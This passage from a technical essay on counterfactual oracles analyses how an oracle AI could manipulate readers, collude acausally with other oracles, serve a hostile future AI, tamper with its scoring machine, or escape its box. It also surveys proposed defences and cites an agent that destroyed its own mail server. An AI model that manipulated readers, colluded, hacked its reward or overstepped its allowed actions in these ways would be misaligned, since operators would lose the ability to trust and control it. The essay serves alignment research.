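At ε = 0.01 that holds unless the loss is more than 99 times the gain, so rare erasure again makes manipulation cheap.

Whether an oracle would join in depends on how it reasons. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes, and one oracle's message has no effect on what the other writes. Under functional decision theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that similar agents may also run. It may conclude that if it writes the harmful message, its counterpart will too. Then the expected profit 𝔼(F | E, o) depends on o, and the proof's independence step fails. The formula for R does not determine which kind of reasoning the oracle uses.

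Armstrong found that building the oracle as a causal reasoner, an obvious remedy, is not enough if someone else's oracle reasons functionally and each oracle knows the other's code. The other oracle can commit itself to the harmful message. The causal reasoner treats that message as fixed and calculates that the hostile AI will give it the best score for replying with a harmful message too. Two causal reasoners would also write harmful messages if they expected them from each other, because in Armstrong's model each harmful message is the best reply to the other, although he regards a group made up only of causal reasoners as safe. A commenter on Armstrong's post makes a similar point about two oracles that merely simulate the future, one to forecast share prices and the other crop yields. Both forecasts could encode the same hostile AI, and each would be accurate given the other.

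Armstrong next proposed a hybrid oracle. It first works out what the others would do if it, and anything that reasons as it does, were going to give a blank answer. It then treats their behaviour as fixed and chooses its best reply. Nobody gains by offering a deal to an oracle that will give a blank answer, so the other oracle stays honest, and the hybrid's best reply is to be honest too. This breaks the deal in the simple case. Armstrong acknowledged that the method fails against an oracle that writes the harmful message no matter what, unless the hybrid can recognize the commitment as a bluff. He also expected such an agent to design successors that reason differently. One of his earlier methods for blocking acausal trade does not apply, because the hostile AI would probably be able to see what the oracles had done.

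The commenter who gave the crop example suggests that each oracle should imagine a world in which every computation equivalent to its own returns "Null". If every other oracle did the same, each would face one fewer rival, until only one oracle was left. The commenter compares this to a simulated world in which every attempt to calculate the millionth digit of pi gives 7, and concedes that "the same computation" is hard to define formally.

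All of this comes from models with two possible messages and assumed payoffs. The danger also requires an oracle that can encode a working AI design in spare digits. A forecast rounded to three significant figures can take about a thousand values, or about ten bits, which leaves very little room for a design. Armstrong replies that many narrow oracles could each contribute a fragment of it.

### A hostile agent inside the forecast

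A contest participant, cousin_it, raised a problem that can arise with only one oracle. Suppose a hostile AI will take over the world before the scoring date. It can then read the erased answer, which is still stored, and control both the profit and the scoring machine. If the answer contains a plan for building such an AI sooner, the hostile AI can reward the oracle with a perfect score. The oracle can foresee this by ordinary causal reasoning. The premise that nobody learns an erased answer fails here because the hostile AI reads it.

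The hostile AI gains nothing from this in its own world, where people never saw the plan. As Dai noted, it must be willing to accept a loss there to benefit a version of itself in the world where people did read the answer. If it is willing, oracles with overlapping forecasts can form a chain. An oracle that runs on Monday and forecasts Wednesday can serve a hostile AI due on Tuesday. An oracle that runs on Sunday can serve the hostile AI that Monday's answer would produce, and so on for earlier days.

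Participants proposed breaking the chain by suspending all oracles for N days whenever an oracle with an N-day forecast has an erasure. Armstrong considered shorter forecasts, joint erasure and a date that no forecast may span. He also considered having the oracle earn its reward continuously, with early reward counting far more than late reward. The oracle would lose everything if the operators shut it down before the end. If each month's reward is worth half the previous month's, a hostile AI that takes over after six months can affect less than 2 percent of the total, so a 2 percent risk of shutdown is enough to make the bargain a bad one for the oracle.

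A hostile agent can also do harm without making any bargain. One contest entry, apparently Dai's, asks an oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum. Another participant asked what would happen if an AI had written some of those posts to manipulate people. An accurate oracle would reproduce those posts. The suggested fix was to have the oracle predict posts on a private forum instead, which helps only as long as the forum stays private.

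Another entry uses differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single record affects a result much, to limit the damage. Suppose hostile AIs wrote ten of a hundred predicted messages, and changing one message can alter the probability of any result by at most 1 percent. All ten together can then alter it by about 10 percent. But this much randomness would completely scramble the text of the messages, as the participant who proposed it acknowledged.

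### An oracle that suspects a simulation

Dai also lists the worry that the oracle might conclude it is probably running inside a simulation, and that the simulators will at some point change the data used to score it. To score well, it would give the answer the simulators reward. The oracle in the real world has the same evidence, so it would give the same answer, which might help the simulators take over.

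Maximizing R exactly does not help, because R refers to F, and the oracle's world model determines what it takes F to be. In connection with his hybrid, Armstrong suggested telling the oracle that it is the one in this box, answering this question, and that it should behave as if that were so even if it is not. A critic replied that a simulator could supply the same instruction. Armstrong then proposed giving simulated worlds a prior probability of zero. The critic answered that designers would have to build this prior into the oracle beforehand, because they could not set it by adding anything to the question.

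A commenter under Dai's post describes an odder case, in which an oracle that cares only about its present score might start many extra runs of itself, rigged to hit on the right answer by luck. The present run would then probably be one of them. To do this, the oracle would need a way out of its box. Neither scenario has experimental support, and Dai stresses that the problems on his list are not specific to counterfactual oracles.

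### Accurate answers about an unread world

Even a safe and accurate oracle may be of limited use. Trazzi argues that predictions can become arbitrarily wrong once people read them, depending on how many people do and how strongly they react. One reply is that an oracle that does not search for self-confirming answers will probably cause only small accidental distortions. This is plausible for many questions, but not in the case of company 20.

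Some answers keep most of their value when people read them. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle used it to automate or speed up difficult human work. A proof that researchers would have found next year is still valid if they read it today. But Dai notes that the oracle has no reason to predict a disaster severe enough to destroy it or its scoring system, so a reassuring forecast may give a false sense of security. He also asks what an oracle will do if it cannot predict people exactly, since its nearest approximation to a human author might have values that no human has.

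People can also build something dangerous from safe answers. In another contest entry, the oracle predicts which action a committee would recommend and the system then carries out that action, which makes the system an agent whatever the oracle's own objective is.

For users who need to know what will happen after they read the answer, *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes that the oracle report a set of self-consistent values instead of choosing one. In its simplest form, such a report on the bank run would give 10, 60 and 90 percent together, and readers would have to decide how to interpret them.

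### Which objections the assumption answers

| Objection | If the oracle maximizes R exactly | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| It escapes to improve later scores | Answered | Nothing further needed |
| It sways readers to gain in read episodes | Answered | Nothing further needed |
| It acts through hardware or a network | Remains | A stronger box, or an objective that ignores its own influence on F |
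| Operators ask again | Remains | A rule that operators keep |
| Several oracles settle on a self-confirming answer | Remains | An objective that pays only if all answers stay hidden |
| Oracles cooperate against their users | Remains | Control over how each oracle reasons about the others |
| A hostile agent controls the score | Remains | An objective with joint erasure, short forecasts or heavily discounted rewards |
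| The forecast reproduces hostile text | Remains | Limits on what people ask |
| The oracle believes it is in a simulation | Remains | Control over its prior beliefs |
| The answer describes an unread world | Remains | An objective that asks for a set of self-consistent answers |

Several alternative objectives depend on direct specification more than the original does. If ten oracles each have an independent erasure probability of 0.01, all ten answers are erased together once in 10²⁰ rounds, so a training process would never include an example of this.

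Hubinger's later attempt to stop cooperation across a tree of subquestions has a similar weakness. He subtracted from each answer's loss the average loss on the other erased questions, so that the losses summed to zero and the oracles could not all gain together. He noted that the subtracted term does not depend on the answer being scored, so gradient descent would train the same network with or without it.

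## Ways to install an objective without training on it

Hubinger's subtracted term has no effect on training and could matter only to a system that evaluates the whole formula when it chooses an answer. Designers might try to build such a system by writing all of it by hand, or by writing only the objective and letting the system learn how the world works. They might also state the objective in words to a model that already follows instructions, or find the goal inside a trained network and overwrite it.

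### Everything written by hand

A programmer could write an oracle for Armstrong and O'Rorke's 26 fictional companies entirely by hand, like a chess program. She enters the two equations for a company's profit, one for hidden forecasts and one for published ones. The program computes the expected value of I_E · S(F, o) for every forecast o from 0 to 30 in steps of 0.1, then prints the best forecast. With the squared penalty as S, it prints 6 for company 20. If she deletes I_E, so that accuracy counts in every episode, and leaves the erasure probability at 0.01, it prints 10.2. The change needs no training examples, and she knows which variables stand for the erasure and the profit because she named them.

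Programmers can write an objective this way only over a model they understand. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) notes that programmers usually understand a model they designed, but may not understand one that an agent learned from experience. He adds that an agent with a fixed model of the world is not very powerful. For a real manufacturer, the programmer would have to guess the equation for profits, and the oracle would report what followed from her guess. A bad guess would make the forecast inaccurate, but it would not give the program an incentive to manipulate anyone, because I_E still multiplies every read episode by zero.

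### A written objective over a learned world model

The next option keeps the written objective and the search, but learns the rules of the world from data. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes this design in detail. A learning algorithm turns past observations into a function L, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. A programmer writes the reward function. The system uses L to build a simulated "planning world", finds the action with the highest expected reward there, and performs that action in the real world. L's quality depends only on how closely it matches reality, so developers can train it without any examples of the reward.

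In the paper's version of the counterfactual oracle, the oracle can only display a text on a screen. In the planning world, the simulated people see a blank screen whatever text the oracle is considering. One function reads the quantity the user asked about from the simulated future, and another measures how well the text predicted it. The planner therefore maximizes 𝔼[S(F, o) | E] for every question, without needing the factor I_E or a long wait for a rare event. For company 20, it would answer 6.

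This moves the difficulty into L, which has to predict how people behave after a blank screen even though the operators would normally show them an answer. The paper suggests still hiding some answers at random to collect data about blank screens, but the oracle would not need a reward for these erasures. The system could also learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer would tell them as little about the current question as a blank screen.

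A learned model can fit every past observation and still be wrong about the effect of an action. The paper's example is a lookup table that stores what followed each observed state but not the action taken. Suppose an oracle's model similarly leaves out whether the screen was blank, and its data come only from published forecasts. If a published forecast of 6 for company 20 was followed by a profit of 7.8, the model would also predict 7.8 after a blank screen. If the operators published 7.8 and the model learned from the result, the forecasts would again climb towards the self-confirming 10.5, even though the written objective had not changed. According to the paper, random exploration and a preference for simpler models make this error less likely.

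### Finding the erasure and the profit in a learned model

The reward function must also read the profit from the simulated future, but a learned model may have no variable labeled "profit". *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* allows for planning worlds that are "almost a black box", in which designers can interpret only the predicted sensor readings. The designers can require these predictions to match the real readings after every action, and then define the reward in terms of the readings.

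For the oracle, that means replacing F with f, the profit recorded in the scoring computer's memory, and E with e, a stored bit that shows whether the random device chose erasure. The designers then install I_e · S(f, o), which differs from the formula in the proof.

The paper illustrates the problem with f using an agent rewarded according to a sensor's count of paperclips. The agent can raise the count by making paperclips, altering the sensor, or altering the computer's memory. Designers can limit the gain from tampering by capping the reward near the most the agent could get without tampering. The squared penalty already caps the score at zero. For the firm that is equally likely to earn 2 or 10, the honest forecast scores −16 on average, so falsifying the record gains at most 16. Under S_g with g(o) = o², a forecast of 1,000 and a matching false record would score 1,000,000, compared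 with 36 for the honest forecast.

The bit e records whether the random device erased the answer, but the proof requires that nobody learns the erased answer. If an engineer finds it in a log file, e still equals 1, and the oracle earns a reward for an answer that somebody read. A planner whose world model included the engineer would have a reason to write answers for her. The blank-screen design does not have to locate the bit, because the designers control the simulated display directly, but it also assumes that the simulated people cannot learn the answer another way.

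Designers could instead try to refer to the profit itself. De Blanc favors objectives about the outside world, since a reward signal is only a proxy for what designers care about. But if an objective refers to things in one model of the world, it may lose its meaning when the agent adopts a better model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects.

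De Blanc's remedy is a function φ that translates each state of the new model into states of the old one. If U assigns values to old states, then U(φ(s)) gives a value for the new state s. To choose φ, he looks for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. In his test, an agent's objective is to stand at the right end of a corridor. It first models the corridor as having four positions, then learns that there are five. The best of ten runs matched the two ends correctly and divided the middle position about equally between the old model's two inner positions, so the agent still aimed for the right end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models.

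A business oracle could face a similar crisis without any new physics. Suppose its first model treats the manufacturer as one object with one profit, and a better model represents subsidiaries, contracts and accounting entries. If the manufacturer splits in two before the scoring date, F might refer to either successor's profit, the sum of both profits, or nothing.

*The Pointers Problem*, a post by John Wentworth, treats this as a general difficulty. Much of what people care about consists of latent variables, which a model infers rather than observes. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, these variables correspond to in the world or in another model. Some, such as the happiness of ghosts, probably correspond to nothing. If designers substitute people's judgments for what people care about, an AI may learn to satisfy only the judgments. In Wentworth's example, people rank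 possible worlds from pictures, and the AI concludes that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

Wentworth also argues that some concepts, such as "tree", describe patterns that help anyone predict the world, so a very different mind could recognize them too. Profit is a fairly good candidate for such a concept, because taxes, dividends and loans all depend on it. "Nobody has learned the answer" is harder to locate, because it concerns the knowledge of everyone who might have seen or inferred the answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke's restriction to questions that a computer can score therefore helps the designers specify F, but helps them much less with E.

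### Counting only the direct effect of an answer

A commenter on Trazzi's post proposed an objective under which reward would not have to depend on erasure. The agent would maximize only the "natural direct effect" of its prediction, the part that does not pass through the state of the world. The commenter thought the zero rewards and the shutdown were over-engineering, because designers could write an objective that covers only one episode. Trazzi did not know enough about this kind of causal analysis to say whether the proposal would work.

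A causal influence diagram makes the proposal precise. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, define it as a graph with nodes for an agent's decision, its utility and everything else that matters, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An oracle whose answers people read has two routes from its answer to its score:

answer o → readers' reactions W → profit F → score S

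answer o → score S

The lower route exists because the scoring system compares the answer with the profit. The upper route gives the oracle a reason to influence its readers. In a diagram like this, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome without such a chain.

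In this diagram, erasure removes the arrows into the score if people read the answer, and removes the arrow from the answer to the readers if they do not.

The natural direct effect leaves the world as it is and excludes the upper route from the objective. Let ō be a default answer, such as a blank screen, and let F_ō be the profit that would follow it. The natural direct effect of answering o is

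NDE(o) = 𝔼[S(F_ō, o)] − 𝔼[S(F_ō, ō)].

The first term scores the real answer against the profit that would have followed a blank one. The second term is the score of the blank answer. Designers can set it to any fixed number because it does not affect the choice of o. For company 20, F_ō is 6, so under the squared penalty the best answer is 6 rather than the self-confirming 10.5.

Wei Dai's "unnatural" agent, which minimizes its loss as if it had no influence on the value it predicts, would behave in much the same way. However, the definition covers only influence that starts from the decision o. If the computation that produces the answer also sends data over a network, the objective excludes the effects of sending that data only if the designers include the act in the diagram.

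This objective also tolerates small errors better than erasure does, because it rewards the honest answer in every episode. Suppose the installed objective also gives a weight w to accuracy about the actual profit after publication. The best forecast for company 20 is then

o = 6 + 4.5 · b / (1 + b), where b = 0.16w.

If w is 0.01, the forecast is about 6.01. With an erasure probability of 0.01, the same weight on read episodes produced a forecast of 6.62.

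*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea to agents that act over many steps. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, and gives people's political beliefs as a possible example. A path-specific objective evaluates each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after a default action. For an oracle, the delicate part would be its readers' beliefs.

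In one example, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10. An ordinary reward-maximizer pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long one. If the second agent pushes the person in through a random mistake, it then takes the short path. An oracle with such an objective would likewise have no reason to start a panic among lenders, but it would take account of one that had already begun.

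Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment simulates a system that recommends articles to users. The designers do not want it to manipulate the users' interests. The path-specific objective slowed the change in those interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part of the world to be "stable", meaning that side effects the system has no motive to cause are unlikely to do harm. The parts of the world that published forecasts affect may not be stable in this sense. An honest forecast of 6 still raises company 20's profit to 7.8, and an honest warning about a bank could still cause a run.

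The method also requires a lot of causal knowledge. Designers have to decide which variables the diagram contains, which arrows connect them and which parts are delicate, and they must be able to observe things like beliefs at least partly. They must also choose a default action and estimate what would have followed it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, writing a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or assuming that it stays the same. Assuming no change would mislead an oracle if the manufacturer's lenders were already losing confidence for other reasons.

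Data alone may not settle these questions. Beyond a single time step, experiments cannot generally identify path-specific effects, because the same early event may influence the result both through a route that counts toward the objective and through one that does not. Designers then need a simulator or further assumptions. A single forecast is easier, because they know how the scoring works and need only the range of profits that would follow if the answer were hidden, which they can measure by hiding a random sample of answers. The commenter on Trazzi's post proposed collecting data in a similar way, by making random predictions and randomly deciding whether anyone reads them. Those data would train the world model and leave the objective as written.

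Everitt and colleagues point out another limit, which is that their diagrams assume the agent uses causal decision theory. If an oracle treats its answer as evidence of what similar oracles will write, no arrow represents that connection, so removing arrows does not remove the incentive to cooperate with those oracles.

### An instruction to a trained model

Designers can also state the objective in a prompt to a large language model. They write a few sentences, and everything else comes from training, including the world model and the tendency to follow prompts.

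Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. At this stage, the model treats an instruction as more text to continue. After "Forecast the profit of company 20", it might produce another exam question, because exam questions often follow one another. Developers then usually train the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses, and reward it for responses that people prefer. This adjusts the parameters so that the model usually does what it is told. With different examples, the same procedure could produce a model that does the opposite.

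A prompt therefore has a different role from a chess program's written evaluation function. The chess program has a search routine that compares moves by the score this function gives them. A language model f(x; θ) receives the prompt as part of its input x, and its parameters θ determine what it does with that input. The model may contain nothing that compares possible answers by the score the prompt describes.

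A prompt could count as direct specification under the definition used here, because developers need not train the model on the particular objective the prompt states. But they must rely on the model's training to follow instructions in general, and that training must carry over to an unfamiliar request. The inner alignment question is then whether the model has learned to pursue whatever objective it is given.

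For the counterfactual oracle, a prompt might describe the random device, the squared penalty and the zero reward for read answers, and tell the model to maximize its expected score. Nobody has to find how the network represents profit, because the model has already learned how people use the word. But the formula adds little here. Armstrong and O'Rorke designed it so that a reward-maximizer would report 𝔼(F | E). If a model reliably follows instructions, the operators can simply ask it what company 20 will earn if nobody sees the forecast. Describing a score in the prompt gives a less reliable model no dependable reason to maximize that score.

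*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a language-model agent that had to choose between obeying its owner and keeping another person's secret. It could have asked that person to change a password, but it destroyed its own mail server instead, apparently without realizing that its owner would also lose access to it. The paper attributes this to a lack of common sense about the effects of the agent's actions. It adds that an agent's provider and owner both shape its decisions, and leaves open whose values should prevail when they conflict. One incident cannot show how often instructions fail to govern a model's behaviour, but an oracle's operators would also share control with the provider, because their prompt would have to work alongside whatever the provider had trained the model to do.

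### Redirecting a search inside a network

The remaining option is to change the goal inside the network. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes a method he calls "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the network's internal concept for what they want, find the process that searches for ways to achieve a goal, and point that process at the concept. If this worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, although people would still have to choose the right target. An objective that rewards the oracle once in 10²⁰ rounds would also be no harder to install than one that rewards it every round.

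The post reports no experiments. It assumes that the network has concepts close enough to human ones and contains a general search process whose target researchers can replace. Wentworth thinks they would probably have to express the target in the network's own "concept-language" and repeat the procedure during training, before a partly trained system could act on the wrong goal. For the counterfactual oracle, they would need to express "nobody learns this answer", "the firm's profit" and "only this episode" in that language. *The pointer resolution problem*, another post about the proposal, warns that a network's versions of human concepts could be very fuzzy, even if they exist.

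The assumption about search drew the most criticism in the comments. One commenter thinks a trained system will probably rely heavily on shortcuts that suit its original goal, because searching every possible plan would take too long. Another points to Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for winning. Changing its goal to maximizing its number of pawns would leave the search intact but require new heuristics and probably a recomputed table of endgames.

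The oracle would have the same trouble if its shortcuts produced only a few candidate answers. Suppose training on published forecasts has taught a network to consider 9, 10, 10.5 and 11 for company 20, and to choose 10.5. If researchers change the final step so that the network chooses the candidate that is most accurate in erased episodes, it will choose 9, the closest candidate to the best answer, 6. The new objective is correct, but the network can't choose 6 because its search never considers it.

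Wentworth replies that a capable system can generate shortcuts for new goals. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance between any two points as a rough guide to the length of the route. He adds that people can take on tasks as different as finding housing at short notice and shipping books abroad. They do this by using the same search for many smaller goals, so researchers would have to replace only the overall goal and let the search keep setting its own subgoals. The commenter who raised the objection accepts that a trained system could work this way, but still expects most systems to depend more on specialized shortcuts.

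Even if the method works, Wentworth does not consider it robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The counterfactual oracle can tolerate only a small error of this kind. At an erasure probability of 0.01, an edit that left two percent of an old goal of influencing readers in place would still produce a manipulative oracle, because the threshold calculated earlier is roughly one percent.

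## Training on erased answers instead of specifying the objective

Developers who cannot write an objective into an oracle or edit one into a network can still train a network on the answers that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained their network this way on the 26 fictional companies. The proof about a reward-maximizer no longer applies directly, because nobody has shown that the trained network maximizes reward.

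### The training loop

The network f(x; θ) starts with some parameters θ, and the system repeats the same steps for every question:

1. The network answers question x with o = f(x; θ), and the system stores the answer where nobody can see it.
2. A random device decides, with probability ε, to hide the answer for good. Otherwise the operators read it, and the parameters stay as they are.
3. If the device has hidden the answer, the system waits for the outcome F and computes the loss (o − F)².
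4. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that loss.

In one line, with I_E again equal to 1 for a hidden answer and 0 otherwise, the update is

θ ← θ − η · I_E · ∇(f(x; θ) − F)².

On average, this moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on hidden answers, and a small ε only slows progress. With enough erasures and a flexible enough network, the answers should approach 𝔼(F | E), which a perfect maximizer of R would also report.

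A maximizer would compare possible answers by all their consequences, including changes in the outcome F. The gradient treats F as fixed and measures only how a different answer would have changed the distance to F. Training therefore doesn't reward an answer for having moved the outcome, even if developers train on published answers. But with published answers, the forecasts can still drift to a self-confirming value.

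Armstrong showed both effects in a small simulation. An oracle predicts a number between −5 and 5, and the outcome depends partly on the published prediction. One version always announced the average of the outcomes it had seen so far. In 69.3 percent of 1,000 runs it settled at 4, a self-confirming prediction with an average squared error of 16. In the other runs it got stuck at the lower limit of −5, with an error of 9. It was not steering the outcome towards easy predictions, because −2 was also self-confirming, with an error of only 1, and no run settled there. When the oracle averaged only the outcomes from erased turns, about one turn in ten, it soon settled near 1, the correct answer for an unread prediction.

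Another version learned by trial and error from published answers, as a reinforcement learner would. It tried 101 predictions, observed what followed each one, and kept the most accurate. It found the zero-error output that Armstrong had planted to represent hacking the set-up.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that an averaging learner needs erasure. Developers test each parameter setting on data they gathered while other settings were in use, so no setting gains from the effects of its own answers. He granted that the procedure ends at a fixed point and asked why that would be bad. It might not be bad for company 20, since 10.5 is at least accurate once published. In the bank-run example, though, the first forecast would decide whether the bank probably survives, because repeatedly retraining on the published result leads to a 10 percent chance of a run if that forecast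 is below 60 percent and a 90 percent chance if it is above.

### Counterfactual oversight

Christiano had already described a very similar procedure without mentioning oracles. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* begins with the usual approach to supervised learning, in which developers collect and label examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. Conditions may later change, making the old examples irrelevant. The examples may also contain accidental patterns. For example, if most failed firms in the records happened to share an auditor, a bankruptcy forecaster might learn to look for the auditor's name.

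The natural remedy is to keep training while the system is in use, on examples drawn at random from the cases it handles. Labelling every case would cost too much, so people label a small fraction. Christiano's procedure, counterfactual oversight, adds the rule that any case may become a training example, but the choice comes only after the system has committed to an answer. He expects the procedure to be more than most applications need, and would be surprised if researchers ever had to choose their examples with a cryptographically secure random generator. He values it as a fairly cheap method that should still work for very powerful systems. Before he thought of it, he expected that training with human involvement could not help define correct behaviour for such systems.

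Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the counterfactual oracle as a machine learning system with three essential features. It learns from labelled outcomes that its own answer cannot have influenced. It never stops learning, so it can adjust when conditions change. It trains on randomly selected episodes, so "erasure" just means that the current episode is selected for training.

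Dai's version is similar to Christiano's but not identical. Christiano describes a learner that tries to do what an evaluator would rate highly, and an evaluator who has to read an answer to rate it is open to manipulation. Dai's version rules this out by keeping the answer in a protected system until a computer measures its distance from the label, though people may study the question to produce that label. Dai explains in the comments on his post that Christiano's idea amounts to a counterfactual oracle that predicts people. The system predicts what a human would have told it to do if asked, then follows that prediction.

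Dai at first claimed that reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score without doing the task, is impossible in such a set-up. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that a physical machine computes the loss, and the oracle might be able to affect that machine. Christiano replied that gradient descent does not push a network towards such tampering. He also conceded that a network which gave itself zero loss would stop changing, so training would not remove the behaviour once it had appeared. Dai later noted that he had changed his mind about his claim.

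### What random selection guarantees

Christiano's "formal guarantee" is that there can be no noticeable difference between the cases used for training and the rest, provided the learner cannot predict the selection. It follows from a short calculation. If the draw comes after the answer, and nothing the network can detect helps to predict it, then

P(E | x, o) = ε for every question x and answer o.

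Let B be any property of an answer, such as "more than 3 away from last year's profit" or "contains a threat". By Bayes' rule,

P(B | E) = P(E | B) · P(B) / P(E) = ε · P(B) / ε = P(B).

The same holds for answers that people read, so answers with property B are equally common in both groups. If 2 percent of hidden answers contain threats, the expected share among read answers is also 2 percent. This is true however clever the network is and whatever its objective, as long as it cannot predict which answers will be read. The argument does not require specifying the objective directly.

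The hidden answers match the ones people read, but their consequences differ. A forecast of 6 for company 20 has no error when it stays hidden and an error of 1.8 when people read it. Christiano concludes that a learner that behaves well on training data must also behave well in use, but for an oracle this holds only if "well" refers to the answer itself. The automatic score limits the conclusion further, to accuracy. If the network surrounds a correct number with alarming words, those words are just as common in hidden answers, but training doesn't correct them because they don't affect the score.

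The guarantee also fails if the draw is predictable, even if the network does not behave strategically. Suppose the device never hides answers at weekends because the scoring computer is offline. The network then receives no corrections for weekend questions. If those differ from weekday questions, for instance because they concern retailers, its answers to them may stay bad indefinitely.

When other oracles publish forecasts, each network learns from outcomes that the others have influenced. A commenter on Dai's post expects such networks to learn manipulative predictions from one another. With two oracles whose answers are erased independently 1 percent of the time, forecasts for company 20 would drift to about 10.39, where the two planners settled in the earlier calculation. Here neither network has to reason about the other, because the recorded profits already reflect the other's influence.

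Random selection also turns the oracle's use into a randomized experiment on the effect of forecasts, a benefit that is not part of the proof. If the operators also record profits after published answers, they can see that company 20 earns 6 when the answer is erased and 7.8 when it is published. Investors who could not previously correct the counterfactual forecast would then know how far to adjust it. Profits that follow published answers must be kept out of the oracle's training data, or its forecasts will start drifting towards 10.5 again.

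### Bad answers before the first correction

The erasure probability doesn't change which answer is best for a perfect maximizer of R, but it does determine how many mistakes reach readers while a network is still learning.

Let ε be 1 percent, and suppose the network has a fault that produces bad answers of a kind the score can detect. There is a 99 percent chance that people read the first bad answer. The number of bad answers they read before the device hides one follows a geometric distribution, with mean

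(1 − ε) / ε = 0.99 / 0.01 = 99.

The first hidden bad answer is among the first 69 bad answers about half the time, but there is a 5 percent chance that readers see 300 or more before it.

One correction may not be enough, because gradient descent takes small steps. Suppose developers first trained the network on published results, so that it starts with a forecast of 10.5 for company 20, and each correction from a hidden answer then closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the correct value of 6. After k corrections the forecast is 6 + 4.5 · 0.9ᵏ, so it takes 37 corrections to come within 0.1 of 6.

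| Erasure probability | Chance that people read a given bad answer | Average number read before the first hidden one | Average number of questions about company 20 before 37 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 74 |
| 10% | 90% | 9 | 370 |
| 1% | 99% | 99 | 3,700 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 999 | 37,000 |

These figures assume that the outcome is known immediately, but a company's accounts may take a year to appear. If the network gives ten bad answers a week, readers will see about 515 more before the scoring system can score the first hidden one.

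A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. After 100,000 questions to a network that does not change, about 1,000 answers have stayed hidden. Even if none of those was bad, the true rate of bad answers could still be as high as 0.3 percent, since a network with that rate would produce a clean record about one time in twenty. Readers would then have seen about 297 bad answers among the other 99,000. Rare kinds of questions are even harder to check. If 30 of the 100,000 questions concerned bank runs, there is a 74 percent chance that the device hid none of those answers, in which case training included no such question.

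Such a delay may be tolerable for ordinary forecasting errors. But if a single answer could do irreversible harm, the average of 99 hardly matters, because the first such answer has a 99 percent chance of reaching a reader and correcting the oracle later cannot undo the harm. Dai himself warns that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly, "possibly in a malign way", while it is still adjusting.

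### Trazzi's objection

Michaël Trazzi argued that the original design assumes the hard part is already done. Its safety argument starts with an oracle that already maximizes I_E · S(F, o). If people could build a machine that performed optimally on that formula from the start, they could specify some kind of "god oracle", and the rest of the design would just be advice on how to consult it without falling under its influence.

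A real oracle, he said, would have to learn from its record of questions, answers and rewards. Most of the rewards would be zero because people had read the answers, so learning would be extremely slow. Meanwhile, the oracle might hit on an escape message by chance while trying out answers. The many zeros might even confuse it so badly that it never learned the task. The remaining option was to train the oracle in a sandbox and then use it normally, which he did not consider original.

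This criticism of the proof is correct, since Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for producing their maximizer. But the proof at least identifies a better formula to aim for, because a perfect maximizer of R, unlike a perfect maximizer of accuracy in every episode, would not manipulate its readers.

The risk of an accidental escape message depends on what the oracle produces before it has learned anything. One participant in the discussion thought the chance infinitesimal, which is right for random characters. There are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible messages of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 30. Even if 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them could persuade a reader to release the oracle, the chance of producing one at random would be about 10⁻⁴⁷⁷. This estimate does not apply to a network that has already learned from human writing, because its untested answers are fluent text and some may be persuasive.

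### Skipping the update

Another participant, apparently Dai, asked why the oracle should receive a zero reward for read answers when the system could skip the update in those episodes. Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem with the zero rewards. He added that, as he understood it, Armstrong thought a zero reward was equivalent to skipping the update, or at worst would slow learning.

Which of them is right depends on the learning rule. In REINFORCE, a simple method of reinforcement learning, the parameters change by

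η · (R − b) · ∇ log π(o | x),

where π(o | x) is the probability that the network gives answer o to question x, and b is a baseline that developers may subtract to reduce noise. If b is zero, a zero reward changes nothing, as Armstrong expected. Developers often set b to the average reward. For the firm that is equally likely to earn 2 or 10, an honest forecast has an average squared penalty of 16 when hidden, so at ε = 0.01 its average reward is −0.16. After a read answer, R − b is then +0.16, and the update makes that answer more likely whether it was good or bad. Over many episodes these pushes cancel out, but they add noise to a signal that is already faint.

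A cruder learner that only compares average rewards could favor an absurd forecast for a while. Suppose it has tried a forecast of 1,000 on twenty occasions. There is an 82 percent chance that people read all twenty, in which case that forecast's average reward is zero, the best possible and higher than the honest forecast's −0.16.

Skipping the update removes all of this and gives the training loop described above, but it does not restore the proof. The proof concerns a system that compares answers by their expected reward, and skipping the update only keeps false lessons out of the training data. A network trained this way is safe to the extent that its hidden answers show it to be, within the limits of the sampling argument.

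### Training beforehand

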